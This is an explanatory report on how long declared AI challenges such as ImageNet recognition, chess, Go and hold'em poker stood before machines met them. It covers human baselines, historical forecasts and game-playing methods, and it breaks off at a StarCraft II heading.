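# How long AI challenges stand before machines meet them

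## What is a declared AI challenge, and when does its clock start and stop?

Since the early days of artificial intelligence (AI), researchers have judged progress by picking out tasks that people can do and machines cannot. In 1950, the mathematician Alan Turing proposed testing whether a machine could hold a written conversation well enough to pass for a person. Others chose chess, speech transcription or object recognition in photographs. Machines have since passed many of these tests. Dated documents usually record when a test was set and when it was passed, so one can work out how long each test lasted and ask whether machines pass newer tests sooner than they passed older ones.

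A *declared challenge* is a task that a named person or body publicly set as a test for machines, with a date and a criterion for success. One example is the yearly contest that a group of computer vision researchers opened in 2010 for programs that name the object in a photograph. *Toward Better AI Milestones*, a Second Thoughts blog post on designing such tests, illustrates why the criterion matters. If the test had been "the first published work of fiction by a machine," it would have been met in 1984, when a simple program called Racter produced a 120-page book of near-nonsense that interested people only because a computer had written it.

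A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule. CIFAR-10, for instance, is a collection of small pictures in ten classes, and a system's score is the share of pictures it puts in the right class. Many declared challenges consist of a benchmark plus a pass mark, often a *human baseline*, meaning the score of particular people under particular conditions. The computer vision researcher Andrej Karpathy (2014) recalled in *What I learned from competing against a ConvNet on ImageNet* that he had sorted CIFAR-10 pictures by hand about four years earlier and got 94% right.

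The *fall* of a challenge is the first documented machine result that meets the stated criterion, such as the chess computer Deep Blue's 1997 match win against the world champion, Garry Kasparov. The *standing time* is the number of years from the declared date to the fall, so a challenge set in 2010 and met in 2015 stood for five years. An *open challenge* is one that no machine has met by the date of counting. A challenge set in 2020 and still unmet in December 2026 has stood for at least six years, and statisticians call its standing time censored because only that minimum is known. The *yearly chance of falling*, or hazard, is the probability that a challenge still standing now will fall in the coming year. If 20 challenges reach the age of five and four of them fall before they turn six, the yearly chance at that age is 20%.

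### Choosing the two dates

The earliest reasonable starting date for a challenge is the day somebody first states the task. The first serious attempt may come within months or decades later. A prize or contest gives a clearer date because it comes with rules, and so does the release of a dataset, because anybody can try the task from that day. Counting from the first statement measures how long the goal went unmet, including years when few people worked on it and computers were too slow to make the work worthwhile. To measure how long researchers needed once they had a shared test, the count has to start at the dataset's release.

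The stopping point is just as unsettled. A machine may win once, beat the best human, or become so dependably superior that people stop competing with it. Deep Blue, for example, won a single game against Kasparov in 1996 but did not win a match against him until 1997. A first win is the easiest of these to date, but also the easiest to get through luck or sloppy rules. Second Thoughts points out that programs "passed" Turing's test as far back as the 1960s, mainly because the judges were unqualified. Dependable superiority means much more, but it seldom has a date, because someone has to keep measuring after the publicity ends.

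These problems matter most when comparing old challenges with new ones. Old challenges often survive as remarks in essays and memos, so their clocks start early. Recent ones tend to begin as datasets, with a release date and a public ranking of scores. Subtracting dates without accounting for this difference makes challenges appear to be met faster than they used to be, even if machines are improving at the same rate.

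### Image recognition, worked through

Image recognition has an unusually early and well-documented start. In *The Summer Vision Project*, Papert (1966) asked a group of summer workers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to build "a significant part of a visual system". By the end of July, the programs were to analyse scenes of balls, bricks and cylinders that did not overlap, against a uniform background. In August, the group was to move on to busier surfaces, such as a cigarette pack with writing on it, and then to tools and cups. The final goal was "object identification", in which the system would name objects by matching them with a vocabulary of known ones. Leslie Lamport programmed for the project that summer and described his programs in his own memo, *Summer Vision Programs* (1966). The challenge was therefore both first stated and seriously attempted in 1966, but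 Papert's memo was a work plan for his own group and set no score that would count as success.

ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted by what they show, came 43 years later. Its makers released it in 2009, and by 2014 it held about 14 million images. The contest built on it opened in 2010 and used 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million training pictures. A program may offer five guesses for each test picture, and the *top-5 error* is the share of pictures for which none of the five matches the single correct label. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), the organisers' history of the contest, puts the best top-5 error of 2010 at 28.2%. In 2012 a neural network now known as AlexNet reached 16.4% using only the contest's training pictures and 15.3% with additional ones, while the next best team reached 26.2%. Google's entry,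 GoogLeNet, reached 6.7% in 2014.

Until then the contest had ranked entries but set no pass mark. Karpathy, then a doctoral student in the Stanford laboratory that organised it, wanted to know how an error of 6.7% compared with a person's, so he took the test himself. For each picture he had to pick five of the 1,000 categories, which were listed beside it with 13 sample images each. He practised on 500 pictures and then labelled 1,500 from the test set, averaging about one a minute, although a breed of dog or a species of monkey could take him several minutes. His error was 5.1%, compared with GoogLeNet's 6.8% on the same 1,500 pictures. Russakovsky and colleagues calculated that chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 2% of the time.

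The human reference of 5.1% held for five months. In February 2015, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) reported a top-5 error of 4.94% for a system built at Microsoft Research, and called it the first result to surpass human-level performance on the task. Google researchers followed within days with 4.8%. The Microsoft system's margin was 0.16 of a percentage point, but the human rate was measured on 1,500 pictures and has a sampling uncertainty of roughly one point in either direction. The margin is therefore far too small to show that the system was better even than Karpathy. He, Zhang and colleagues also wrote that their result did not mean that machine vision outperforms human vision in general.

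If we still take February 2015 as the date the challenge fell, how long it stood depends on the starting date, as follows. Two of the starting points, LeNet and PASCAL VOC, come from *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the pace of AI progress.

| Start event | Date | Time until February 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Papert's summer vision project at MIT | July 1966 | 49 years |
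| LeNet, a pioneering neural network for classifying images | 1998 | 17 years |
| First PASCAL VOC contest, a smaller forerunner of ImageNet's | 2005 | 10 years |
| Release of the ImageNet dataset | 2009 | 6 years |
| First ImageNet contest | 2010 | 5 years |
| Publication of Karpathy's human baseline | September 2014 | 5 months |

The longest of these times is more than a hundred times the shortest, and both have problems. Counting from 1966 treats a loose ambition involving cups and bricks as the same challenge as a specific test that included 118 breeds of dog, so the total reflects the difference between the two tasks as much as the slow progress of machines. Counting from 2014 is the strictest choice, because a challenge needs a criterion and "beat 5.1%" did not exist before then. But it makes the task look far too easy, since human performance was measured only because a program was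 already close. The contest's opening in 2010 is the most useful compromise. From then on, the task and scoring rule were fixed and many teams were trying, although the list of categories changed slightly until 2012 and nobody had yet said what score would count as human.

### How much one human can prove

ImageNet's stop date would have been different if someone other than Karpathy had set the human score. Russakovsky and colleagues also had a second annotator, who practised on only 100 pictures, labelled 258 and got 12.0% wrong. In nearly half of those errors, the annotator had failed to spot the right category in the list. If this person had set the human score, machines would have beaten it in 2013, when the best contest entry that used only the supplied training pictures had an error of 11.7%. At AI Impacts, staff and a few friends tried the task without training and got between 11%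 and 26% of the pictures wrong. Their median error was 19%, which AlexNet had already beaten in 2012.

One can also set the bar higher. Both of the 2014 annotators had labelled the same 204 pictures, and if a picture counts as correct whenever at least one of them got it, their joint error falls to 2.4%. When ImageNet (2017) looked back on the contest, its slides put the best error of 2016 at 3%, still above that. (The 204 pictures were easier than average for GoogLeNet, so the two figures are not strictly comparable.)

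The scoring rule also favoured the machines. ImageNet has five kinds of turtle, and a program allowed five guesses can name them all and be marked correct without being able to tell them apart. *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) replaced the five guesses with one, which counts as correct if it matches anything in the picture. The researchers had to check the predictions of 72 models on about 40,000 images by hand, and found that 18% of the pictures in the original validation set had more than one right answer. Five of them then trained on 3,000 images, wrote a 400-page labelling guide, and labelled 2,000 pictures each, which took a median of 36 hours.

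The five labellers' accuracy on the original pictures ranged from 91.9% to 97.3%. The best model of 2020 scored 95.5%, and the early 2015 systems that had supposedly overtaken people scored 3 to 9 percentage points below the labellers. On a new test set that other researchers had collected by the original method, the models' accuracy fell by 5 to 8 points and the labellers' by less than one. It is fair to object that the labellers had a stake in the paper and that three of them had seen the test images during the earlier checking, at least six months before, though the most accurate labeller had not.

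*When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) later compared newer models with the same best labeller, on the same sample of 1,000 pictures but with corrected labels. The labeller scored 97.4%, and two models did better across all the classes, though the human kept a slight lead on inanimate objects. If the challenge ends only when machines dependably beat a well-trained person, it therefore ended in 2022 at the earliest, twelve years after the first contest instead of five. Some of the progress in between was also smaller than it looked. In *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues collected new labels for the validation pictures and found that recent models had gained substantially less on them than on the old ones. They suspected that the field had begun to fit the quirks of ImageNet's original labelling procedure, which a human who has not studied them cannot exploit.

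Baselines set by hired raters have a different weakness, because the raters may be rushing. CIFAR-10 has a second human baseline besides Karpathy's 94%, from crowd workers who labelled its pictures for a dataset meant to capture ordinary human errors. *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (2023) reports that these workers score between 81.9% and 82.8%, while thirteen kinds of model, all trained on the workers' faulty labels, score between 84.5% and 89.9%. A program that scores 89% therefore beats the crowd workers but falls five points short of Karpathy. Workers paid a small sum per picture do best by answering quickly, and these had no reason to think their labels would be used to compare humans with machines. A machine that beats them may still be well behind a person who cares about the answer.

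For these reasons, the rest of this report gives the start and end events for every standing time, and identifies the humans when the end depends on a human baseline. Image recognition, for example, stood for five years, from the first ImageNet contest in 2010 to February 2015, when a published top-5 error first fell below Karpathy's 5.1%.

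## How long did chess and Go stand?

The end date is clearer for chess and Go than for image recognition, because a match against a champion produces a definite score, while accuracy at recognizing images has to be estimated from a sample of photographs. The start date is just as unclear. Over several decades, people proposed the goal, forecast it, bet on it and offered money for it, and they did not all define success the same way.

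### Chess, from Shannon's plan to Deep Blue

In March 1949 Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, told a convention in New York how a general-purpose computer could play chess. He published the talk in 1950 as *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*. Chess appealed to him because its moves and goal are exact, because it is neither trivial nor hopelessly hard, and because most people believe that playing it well takes thinking. He hoped that a chess program would help with other problems, such as translation and the routing of telephone calls. He aimed for a skilful game, "perhaps comparable to that of a good human player", which was a low bar by later standards.

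Shannon first ruled out perfect play. A typical position offers about 30 legal moves and a typical game lasts about 40 moves by each side, which gives some 10^120 possible lines of play. A machine that checked one of them every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its opening move. He proposed instead that the program look a few moves ahead and score each resulting position. His example formula adds up a side's pieces (9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight, 1 for a pawn), adds 0.1 for each of that side's legal moves, subtracts 0.5 for each badly placed pawn, and then subtracts the opponent's total. The king counts 200, so no other gain can make up for losing it.

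The program then works backwards from the scores. Suppose White has three moves and Black has three replies to each. Black will pick the reply that leaves White worst off, so each of White's moves is worth only as much as its worst outcome. In Shannon's example the worst outcomes are +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the move worth +1. Programmers call this minimax. Deep Blue also combined a search with a scoring function, according to *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), a textbook on game-playing programs.

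By 1957 the challenge had grown to winning the world championship. On 14 November that year, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon gave a banquet address in Pittsburgh that he had prepared with his colleague Allen Newell, later published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). An old mailing-list post, *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, quotes their forecast that a computer would hold the world chess title by 1967, provided that it was allowed to compete. They based the date on recent results and the pace of research. On Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon* page, a contemporary recalls reading about the chess program behind the forecast and laughing because he knew too much about chess. He remembered the speech as a 1956 one, but Simon (1998), in an email headed *citation needed for your prediction about chess*, put it in 1957.

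Simon's forecast was less eccentric at the time than it looks now. Muehlhauser (2016) quotes a history of the field according to which the first AI researchers believed that understanding the essence of great chess would mean reaching the core of human intellect. In the same talk, Simon also predicted that computers would be writing music of real aesthetic value within ten years.

The ten years passed with no machine near the title. In 1968 David Levy, the chess champion of Scotland, bet the AI researcher John McCarthy £500 that he would not lose a match to a computer within the next ten years. Their host that evening, Donald Michie, took half of McCarthy's side of the bet (Levy and Newborn, 1982, *The Levy Bet*). Levy recalled in HuffPost UK's *The Games Computers Play* that the stake was more than six months' pay. By 1973 he was even more confident. PaperBackSwap, a book-exchange site,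 quotes him as writing that he would win even if the bet were extended by ten years, that no program was likely to earn the title of international master (the rank below grandmaster) before 2000, and that an electronic world champion belonged in science fiction.

According to the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet*, Levy saw no point in a formal match until 1977, when a program called Chess 4.5 began to do well. In August 1978 he played its successor, Chess 4.7, in Toronto and won 3½ to 1½, which also won him his bet. The Chess Programming Wiki lists a draw, two wins for Levy, a loss and a final win. Shannon's original standard was a game comparable to a good human player's, and the program arguably met it by beating Levy, an international master, in one game, 28 years after Shannon's paper.

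The Fredkin Prize, which Carnegie Mellon University awarded, finally set a written criterion for the championship in 1980. The top of its three tiers required a win over the world champion. Five graduate students at the university won a lower tier, worth $10,000, in 1989 for Deep Thought, the first machine to reach international master level, according to the Chess Programming Wiki. This disproved Levy's guess about 2000 eleven years before that date. Deep Thought's successor, IBM's Deep Blue, lost its first match against Kasparov in 1996, with one win, two draws and three defeats, and won the rematch in May 1997 by 3½ to 2½. Three of its builders then split the top prize of $100,000, the Los Angeles Times reported in *IBM Deep Blue Team Gets $100,000 Prize*.

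A weaker player can win a six-game match by luck, so Elo ratings, which rise and fall with a player's results, are a steadier measure of strength. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) starts the count in 1957, when the first complete chess program seems to have played at about 800, a beginner's rating. The count ends in 2006, when the program Rybka reached 2902 on a Swedish list of chess computers and passed the highest rating any human had achieved, Kasparov's 2851. Machines therefore took about 49 years to go from beginner to superhuman. The start date is uncertain because it relies on an unsourced chart in a 1999 book, and another chart puts a machine above 1000 in about 1950. The end date assumes that the Swedish list and the human list share a scale. By this estimate, Deep Blue won its match about nine years before machines were clearly better.

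The table subtracts calendar years for both stopping points.

| Start event | Year | Years to Deep Blue's match win (1997) | Years to a rating above any human's (2006) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon's talk | 1949 | 48 | 57 |
| Shannon's paper | 1950 | 47 | 56 |
| Simon and Newell's forecast | 1957 | 40 | 49 |
| Levy's bet (on a match against Levy himself) | 1968 | 29 | 38 |
| Fredkin Prize | 1980 | 17 | 26 |

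By the strict count, chess stood for seventeen years, from the Fredkin Prize to Deep Blue's win, because only the prize set a test that the win meets exactly. Earlier starting dates deserve more weight here than they did for image recognition, because the rules of chess stayed the same between 1950 and 1997 and only the idea of good play changed.

### Why the chess method failed at Go

In Go, two players take turns placing identical stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, trying to surround territory and capturing enemy stones by enclosing them. In a 1965 New Scientist article, which the blog Isegoria reprints at length, the mathematician I. J. Good thought that even a reasonable game of Go would be harder to program than a reasonable game of chess. An experienced player often cannot explain to a beginner why one move is better than another, except by saying that it looks influential or too timid.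 A programmer can use such judgements only after somebody has turned them into numbers, and Good saw hardly any progress on that.

Go programs improved slowly for decades after the first one appeared in 1968. Grace (2020) concludes from informed guesses in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* that programs had passed human beginners by 1987. The guesses are rough because the early programs seldom entered human tournaments and had no ratings. ChessBase's *Forget chess* (2002) quoted a newspaper's verdict that no computer played better than a casual player.

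Deep Blue's method fails at Go for two reasons, the first of which is the number of legal moves. The New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997), published a few weeks after Kasparov's defeat, compared the two games. A chess player has about 35 legal moves and a Go player about 200, so four moves can produce 1.5 million sequences in chess and 1.6 billion in Go. Programs can skip ("prune") branches that cannot affect the choice. With pruning, a chess program that looks fourteen moves ahead, seven by each side, has to examine 50 or 60 billion positions, which takes four or five minutes at Deep Blue's 200 million positions a second. The same search in Go covers about ten thousand trillion positions, and a machine as fast as Deep Blue would need a year and a half for a single move.

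The other obstacle is scoring positions. Even after the year and a half, the program would have no way to judge which of the final positions was good. In chess, counting the pieces gives a useful first estimate. Go stones are all alike, however, and their worth depends on which groups will survive. A group may be "alive", so that no opponent can ever capture it, or "dead", so that no reinforcement can save it, and one stone can decide which. Counting territory also helps little, because a single move can give one player's large territory to the other.

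The lack of a simple way to score an unfinished game of Go was probably a bigger problem for programs than the number of moves, which most popular accounts stress. Chess is also far too large to search to the end, as Shannon showed, but programs mastered it because they can stop early and count pieces. A comparison of games in *Go-bot, Go* (Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto, 2014) supports this. Go on a 9 by 9 board has about 10^38 possible positions and chess has 10^45, so if size were what mattered, programs should have mastered small-board Go first. Yet in 2014 chess programs were superhuman, while small-board Go programs were only about as good as the best professionals. Programs for Japanese chess, which has 10^70 positions, had reached strong professional strength.

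Go programmers had no formula, so they wrote down what good players know. The Many Faces of Go, one of the strongest programs of 1997, recognised about 1,100 patterns of stones and used about 200 strategic ideas, such as attacking a weak group. This let it consider only five or ten of the 200 possible moves. Its author, David Fotland, called brute-force search "completely and utterly worthless for Go". But someone had to extract each piece of knowledge from a human expert and make it precise, and Good had seen no progress on this in 1965. The Ing foundation in Taipei had offered $1.4 million for a program that beat a human champion, and the offer was due to expire in 2000.

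### What random play added

The way around the missing formula was to let the computer finish the game at random, many times, and count the wins. The idea was not new: *Monte Carlo Go*, an early paper on it, already contrasted chess programs, which search a lot and know little, with Go programs, which did the reverse. In 2006 the French computer scientist Rémi Coulom combined random play with a search tree in his program Crazy Stone, and other programmers soon copied him. The method is called Monte Carlo tree search, and Schaeffer and colleagues describe it as four steps that the program repeats until it runs out of time:

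1. Starting from the current position, follow the branches of the search tree to a position at its edge.
2. From there, play random legal moves for both sides until the game ends.
3. Record the win or loss at every position along the path, and forget the random moves.
4. Add one new position to the tree.

A move's score is the share of random games won after playing it. If random play leads to a win 73% of the time after move A and 54% after move B, A looks better. The program mostly explores moves that have done well so far but also tries some it has hardly explored, so the tree grows deepest after the most promising moves. When time runs out, it plays the move with the most wins rather than the highest score, because a score of 70% from only ten games could be luck, unlike 65% from 100,000.

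The method thus avoids Go's scoring problem. In its simplest form, the program needs to know only the legal moves and who has won at the end. In August 2009 Fuego, which Schaeffer and colleagues' group had developed, beat Chou Chun-hsun, one of the world's best players, without a handicap on the small board. Progress on the full board was fast at first, then slowed. By 2014 Crazy Stone could beat top professionals, but only with a head start of four stones, which put it at the level of a very strong amateur.

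Random games are a rough way to judge a position. If only one precise reply wins, the program will usually miss it in random play and count the position as lost. Schaeffer and colleagues were making sensible moves more likely in their random games, for instance by having the program defend stones about to be captured. They expected more refinement of this kind to eventually bring programs up to the level of the best humans.

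### What AlphaGo's networks added

AlphaGo, from the London company DeepMind, kept the tree search and added two neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting the strength of many numerical connections. Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Master* explains that the *policy network* reduces the breadth of the search by proposing a few plausible moves in each position. The *value network* reduces its depth by estimating how likely a position is to end in a win, so the program doesn't have to follow every line to the end.

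DeepMind first trained AlphaGo's policy network to predict the human player's move, using 30 million positions from 160,000 recorded games. The network then improved by playing against itself, with a reward for winning. Finally, the team trained the value network on 30 million positions from self-play. This network scores how good a position is without anyone having to explain why, which Go programmers had been unable to do since 1965. Deep Blue's programmers wrote its scoring rules by hand and could change one, whereas AlphaGo's judgement is spread over the connections of a network and can't be traced to individual rules.

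In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 without a handicap, the first time a program had beaten a professional under regular tournament conditions. But Fan Hui was not among the world's top 300 players. Lee Sedol, who was among the top three, studied the published games and predicted that he would win 5–0 or perhaps 4–1. He lost 4–1 in Seoul in March 2016 to a version of AlphaGo that had continued training since October. In May 2017 AlphaGo won a three-game match against Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world.

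| Start event | Year | Years to the win over Lee Sedol (2016) | Years to the win over Ke Jie (2017) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good's article | 1965 | 51 | 52 |
| First Go program | 1968 | 48 | 49 |
| Deep Blue's win, after which researchers' attention shifted to Go | 1997 | 19 | 20 |

Grace counts from beginner level to top human level and gets more than 30 years, from some time before 1987 to 2017. If the 1968 program already played like a beginner, which she does not rule out, the span was 49 years, the same as in chess. To support the end date, she notes that a later version of AlphaGo won 89 of 100 games against the version that had played Ke Jie. She infers that if the earlier version could beat Ke Jie in more than 11% of games, the later one should beat him in more than half. This inference assumes that playing strength is a single scale, and later attacks on Go programs showed how badly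 such reasoning can fail.

### Why the forecasts missed

Coulom made his own forecast after Crazy Stone beat the Japanese professional Norimoto Yoda with a four-stone head start. Asked when a program would win without one, he said, "I think maybe ten years", but added that he did not like to make predictions. The interview appeared in May 2014, and AlphaGo beat Lee less than two years later. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut, a keen Go player, told The New York Times that it might take a hundred years or longer for a computer to beat humans at Go. Nineteen years later he conceded to the same reporter that he had been "way off". Levy had been telling people that Go would stand until about 2035.

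| Forecaster | When | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell | 1957 | Machine world champion in chess by 1967 | 1997 |
| Levy | 1973 | No program of international master rank before 2000 | 1989 |
| Levy | 1980s | Machine beats the reigning chess champion in 1997 | 1997 |
| Hut | 1997 | Go in a hundred years, maybe longer | 2016 |
| Coulom | 2014 | Go in maybe ten years | 2016 |
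| Levy | until 2015 | Go in about 2035 | 2016 |

Most of these forecasters assumed that the method they knew would keep improving at its recent pace. Simon and Newell expected rapid progress because the field's first programs had only just appeared. Early chess programmers tried to make computers play as people do but, as Schaeffer and colleagues recount, soon found that they could not supply enough strategic knowledge. Programs eventually won by searching deeply with little knowledge, on hardware that did not exist in 1957. Levy made the opposite mistake for the same reason in 1973. He cited more than two decades without conceptual progress, but computers did not need it to win at chess.

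Levy's one exact hit supports this explanation. After winning his bets he published an article asking when brute-force programs would beat Kasparov, and he answered 1997. The method was already in place by then and did not change before the match, so faster hardware carried it along a fairly predictable path. (The account of that success is his own, from 2016, in a piece that also owns up to his failure on Go.)

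Levy reasoned about Go much as Good had half a century earlier, arguing that programmers cannot copy experts' moves if the experts cannot explain them. He was right about the programmers, but neither he nor the specialists expected a program that could learn from the moves without explanations. Plaat, who had worked on game programs since his student days, recalls that his field thought neural networks too slow and too inaccurate for games, and that many master's theses had confirmed this. That opinion began to change only in 2013, when a network learned to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen.

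Funding changed as well, and nobody can predict such changes from a curve of past playing strength. Crazy Stone was largely one academic's project, while AlphaGo had a team of about 20 people at a company that Google had bought for a reported £400 million. Levy in effect named this as his mistake when he wrote that he had failed to reckon with Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, deciding to take on Go. Deep Blue had a similar history, with a dedicated team, about ten years of work and a special-purpose machine.

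This explanation was made in hindsight, and it rests on a handful of forecasts that people remember because they were striking. Surveys of experts are a better test. The explanation also allows for forecasters getting the date right by accident. In 2007 Feng-hsiung Hsu, Deep Blue's chief engineer, likewise predicted that Go would stand for about ten more years, which was nearly right. But he expected chess-style search to succeed and Monte Carlo methods to play no significant part, whereas AlphaGo was built around a Monte Carlo method.

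### The trick that beats superhuman Go programs

AlphaGo's successors became far stronger than any human in ordinary play, but in 2022 researchers found that they have a serious blind spot. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program trained solely to beat KataGo, a leading Go program that anyone can download. It won over 97% of its games against KataGo, according to *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), a work on the weaknesses of game-playing systems. Human amateurs easily beat the attacking program, but it beats KataGo by luring it into a position that KataGo misjudges.

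The most common trap uses a *cyclic group*, a chain of stones that closes into a ring. The attacker lets KataGo build the ring and then slowly surrounds it, and KataGo does not respond until it is too late to save the stones. The attack worked even when KataGo examined up to ten million positions before each move. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned to use the attack without a computer's help and won convincingly against a range of superhuman programs.

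KataGo's developer responded with *adversarial training*, adding positions from the attacks to the program's training data so that it would learn to handle them. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that an earlier attacker, retrained against KataGo's December 2023 version, won 65% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions a move. In February 2024 the developer added examples of that attack to the training data. The researchers retrained the attacker again, and it won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even with KataGo searching 65,536 positions a move. This attack used a larger, more oblong ring. The lower win rates suggest that the defence narrows the range of attacks that work, but a weak player was still winning more than half its games against a superhuman one, in positions that humans find easy to handle.

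KataGo beats strong amateurs, strong amateurs beat the attacker, and the attacker beats KataGo, so strength in Go does not form a single scale. Grace's inference from 89 wins out of 100 relies on such a scale, although her conclusion about Ke Jie may still be correct.

Whether the attacks change the date of Go's fall depends on the criterion. A machine beat a top professional in a match in March 2016, and nothing found since changes that result. If the criterion is a machine that no prepared human can beat, Go had still not fallen in 2024, when the last of these tests took place, and it has been an open challenge since 1965 unless later versions of the programs have closed the gap. That criterion is stricter than any proposed at the time, when people talked of beating the champion. The human who won by hand also had a machine's attack to learn from, while Lee Sedol had only a few published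 games. March 2016 is therefore the better date, 51 years after Good's article and 19 after Deep Blue's win, though programs that could beat the champion could still lose to other players.

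## How long did poker, StarCraft II, Dota 2 and Diplomacy stand?

In chess and Go, both players see the whole board and take turns. In poker, players can't see their opponents' cards. In StarCraft II and Dota 2, players can't see most of the map, and both sides act at the same time, several times a second. In Diplomacy, seven players negotiate in private and then reveal their moves all at once. Between 2008 and 2022 machines did well in each of these games, with results ranging from beating specialists to finishing in the top tenth of an online league.

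### Poker

In Texas hold'em, each player gets two private cards, and the dealer lays out five shared cards in three stages. In each betting round, a player can fold (give up the hand), call (match the opponent's bet) or raise. The limit version fixes the size of the bets, and the no-limit version allows any bet up to all of a player's chips. Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017) report in *DeepStack* that two-player limit hold'em has just under 10^14 decision points, the no-limit game has more than 10^160, and Go has about 10^170.

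Poker's hidden cards are a bigger difficulty than its size. A chess program can score a position without knowing how the players got there, but a poker program has to guess the opponent's cards from the opponent's bets, which depended on the opponent's guesses about the program's cards. The same cards and pot can therefore be worth very different amounts depending on the earlier betting. A poker program that stops its search early, as Deep Blue did in chess, can't rely on a fixed score for each position.

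The first serious poker program was Michael Caro's ORAC, according to *AI Performance on Human Tasks*. It reportedly beat strong players in private in 1983 and mostly lost to champions in 1984, but nobody kept an official record. Sustained research on hold'em began at the University of Alberta, whose group built Loki in 1997. Loki estimated the chance that it held the best hand, and it played better than the average person. In 2002 the group set out the problem in *The Challenge of Poker*. Its program that year, PsOpti, aimed for a strategy that no opponent could beat, but the professional Gautam Rao beat it by exploiting its inability to adapt to him.

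#### How counterfactual regret minimisation works

The Alberta group's next program, Polaris, used *counterfactual regret minimisation* (CFR), which became the standard method for large games with hidden information. The program plays against itself repeatedly. At each decision it calculates how much better or worse each option would have done than the mixture of options it used, and adds this difference, called the option's regret, to a running total. In the next round it chooses options in proportion to their total regret and skips any whose total is negative.

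A toy game shows the arithmetic. Ann and Bob each put one chip in the pot. Ann is equally likely to get a high or a low card, and Bob always holds a middle card. Ann can check, and then they compare cards, or she can bet another chip, and then Bob folds or calls. With the high card Ann always bets. With the low card she loses one chip if she checks. If she bluffs, she wins one chip when Bob folds and loses two when he calls. Both players start by choosing at random, and the table tracks Ann's play with the low card.

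| Round | Ann bluffs | Bob calls | Bluffing earns | Checking earns | Total regret for bluffing | Total regret for checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | −0.5 | −1 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | −2 | −1 | +0.25 | +0.75 |
| 3 | 25% | 100% | −2 | −1 | −0.5 | +1 |

In round 1 Ann's half-and-half mixture earns −0.75 on average. Bluffing would have done 0.25 better, so she switches to bluffing every time. Bob calculates that he should call every time, so bluffing does very badly in round 2. Her choices keep swinging, but their average settles at one bluff for every three low cards, and Bob's at two calls for every three bets. At those rates Ann loses an average of one chip with the low card whether she bluffs or checks, and Bob loses an average of one whether he calls or folds. Neither can gain by changing, a situation called a Nash equilibrium. In a two-player game with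 alternating seats, a player who sticks to the equilibrium cannot lose in the long run.

The word "counterfactual" refers to a weight on each regret. The weight is the probability that the cards and the opponent's choices would lead to this decision if the program always chose the actions that lead there.

#### From limit to no-limit

In 2007 Polaris narrowly lost to two professionals, and in 2008 it beat a team of them at two-player limit hold'em. If the test is beating professionals, machines met the limit hold'em challenge that year, eleven years after Loki. In 2015 another Alberta program, Cepheus, essentially solved the game, with a strategy so close to the equilibrium that opponents have almost nothing to exploit.

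No-limit hold'em was far too large for the same treatment. Programmers shrank it from 10^160 situations to about 10^14 by grouping similar hands and bets, then solved the smaller game. In 2015 Claudico, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, used this method against a team of professionals and lost by 91 *milli-big-blinds* per hand. A milli-big-blind is a thousandth of the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand. Professionals consider 50 a sizeable margin, and a player who folds every hand loses 750. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* calls the match a statistical tie, while Moravčík and colleagues quote a description of it as a "huge margin of victory". Both can be right, because luck matters so much that even 80,000 hands may not be enough to distinguish between players of clearly different skill.

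Moravčík and colleagues' program, DeepStack, uses CFR to solve only the situation in front of it whenever it has to act, instead of preparing a full strategy in advance. It solves up to the end of the betting round. Beyond that point, a neural network estimates what each possible private hand is worth, given what each player is likely to hold. DeepStack also considers only a few bet sizes. Together, these limits cut the problem to about 10^7 decision points, which one graphics card can solve in under five seconds.

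In November and December 2016, 33 professionals from 17 countries played 44,852 hands against DeepStack. It won by 492 milli-big-blinds a hand, more than four standard deviations above zero. After the researchers used a statistical technique to remove much of the luck of the cards, the margin was 486, more than 20 standard deviations above zero. Only eleven players finished the 3,000 hands the researchers had asked for. DeepStack beat ten of them by a statistically significant margin, and its lead over the eleventh was too small to rule out luck. But the players had described themselves as professionals when they signed up, they could play four hands at once, and only the top three got a prize.

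Libratus, Claudico's successor, played 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit hold'em against four specialists from 11 to 30 January 2017. It won by 147 milli-big-blinds a hand, far more than luck could explain. The earlier DeepStack study could also mark the end of the challenge, but January 2017 is the better date because Libratus faced harder opponents. Counting from Loki, two-player no-limit hold'em stood for 20 years.

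With more than two players, an equilibrium strategy no longer protects a player from losing. Pluribus, which Carnegie Mellon built with Facebook, nevertheless beat professionals at six-player no-limit hold'em in 2019. It won about 48 milli-big-blinds a hand over 10,000 hands, with a standard error of 25, so the evidence that it outplayed the professionals is much weaker than for Libratus.

Moravčík and colleagues tested whether poker programs have weaknesses similar to those in Go programs, using a program that knows an opponent's strategy and looks for a way to beat it. It won more than 3,000 milli-big-blinds a hand from four older programs, including top entrants in the 2016 computer poker competition. Those programs would have lost less by folding every hand. Against DeepStack, the attacker lost more than 350 milli-big-blinds a hand. But it assumes that nobody will bet again after its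 own move, and a stronger attacker might still beat DeepStack.

### StarCraft II

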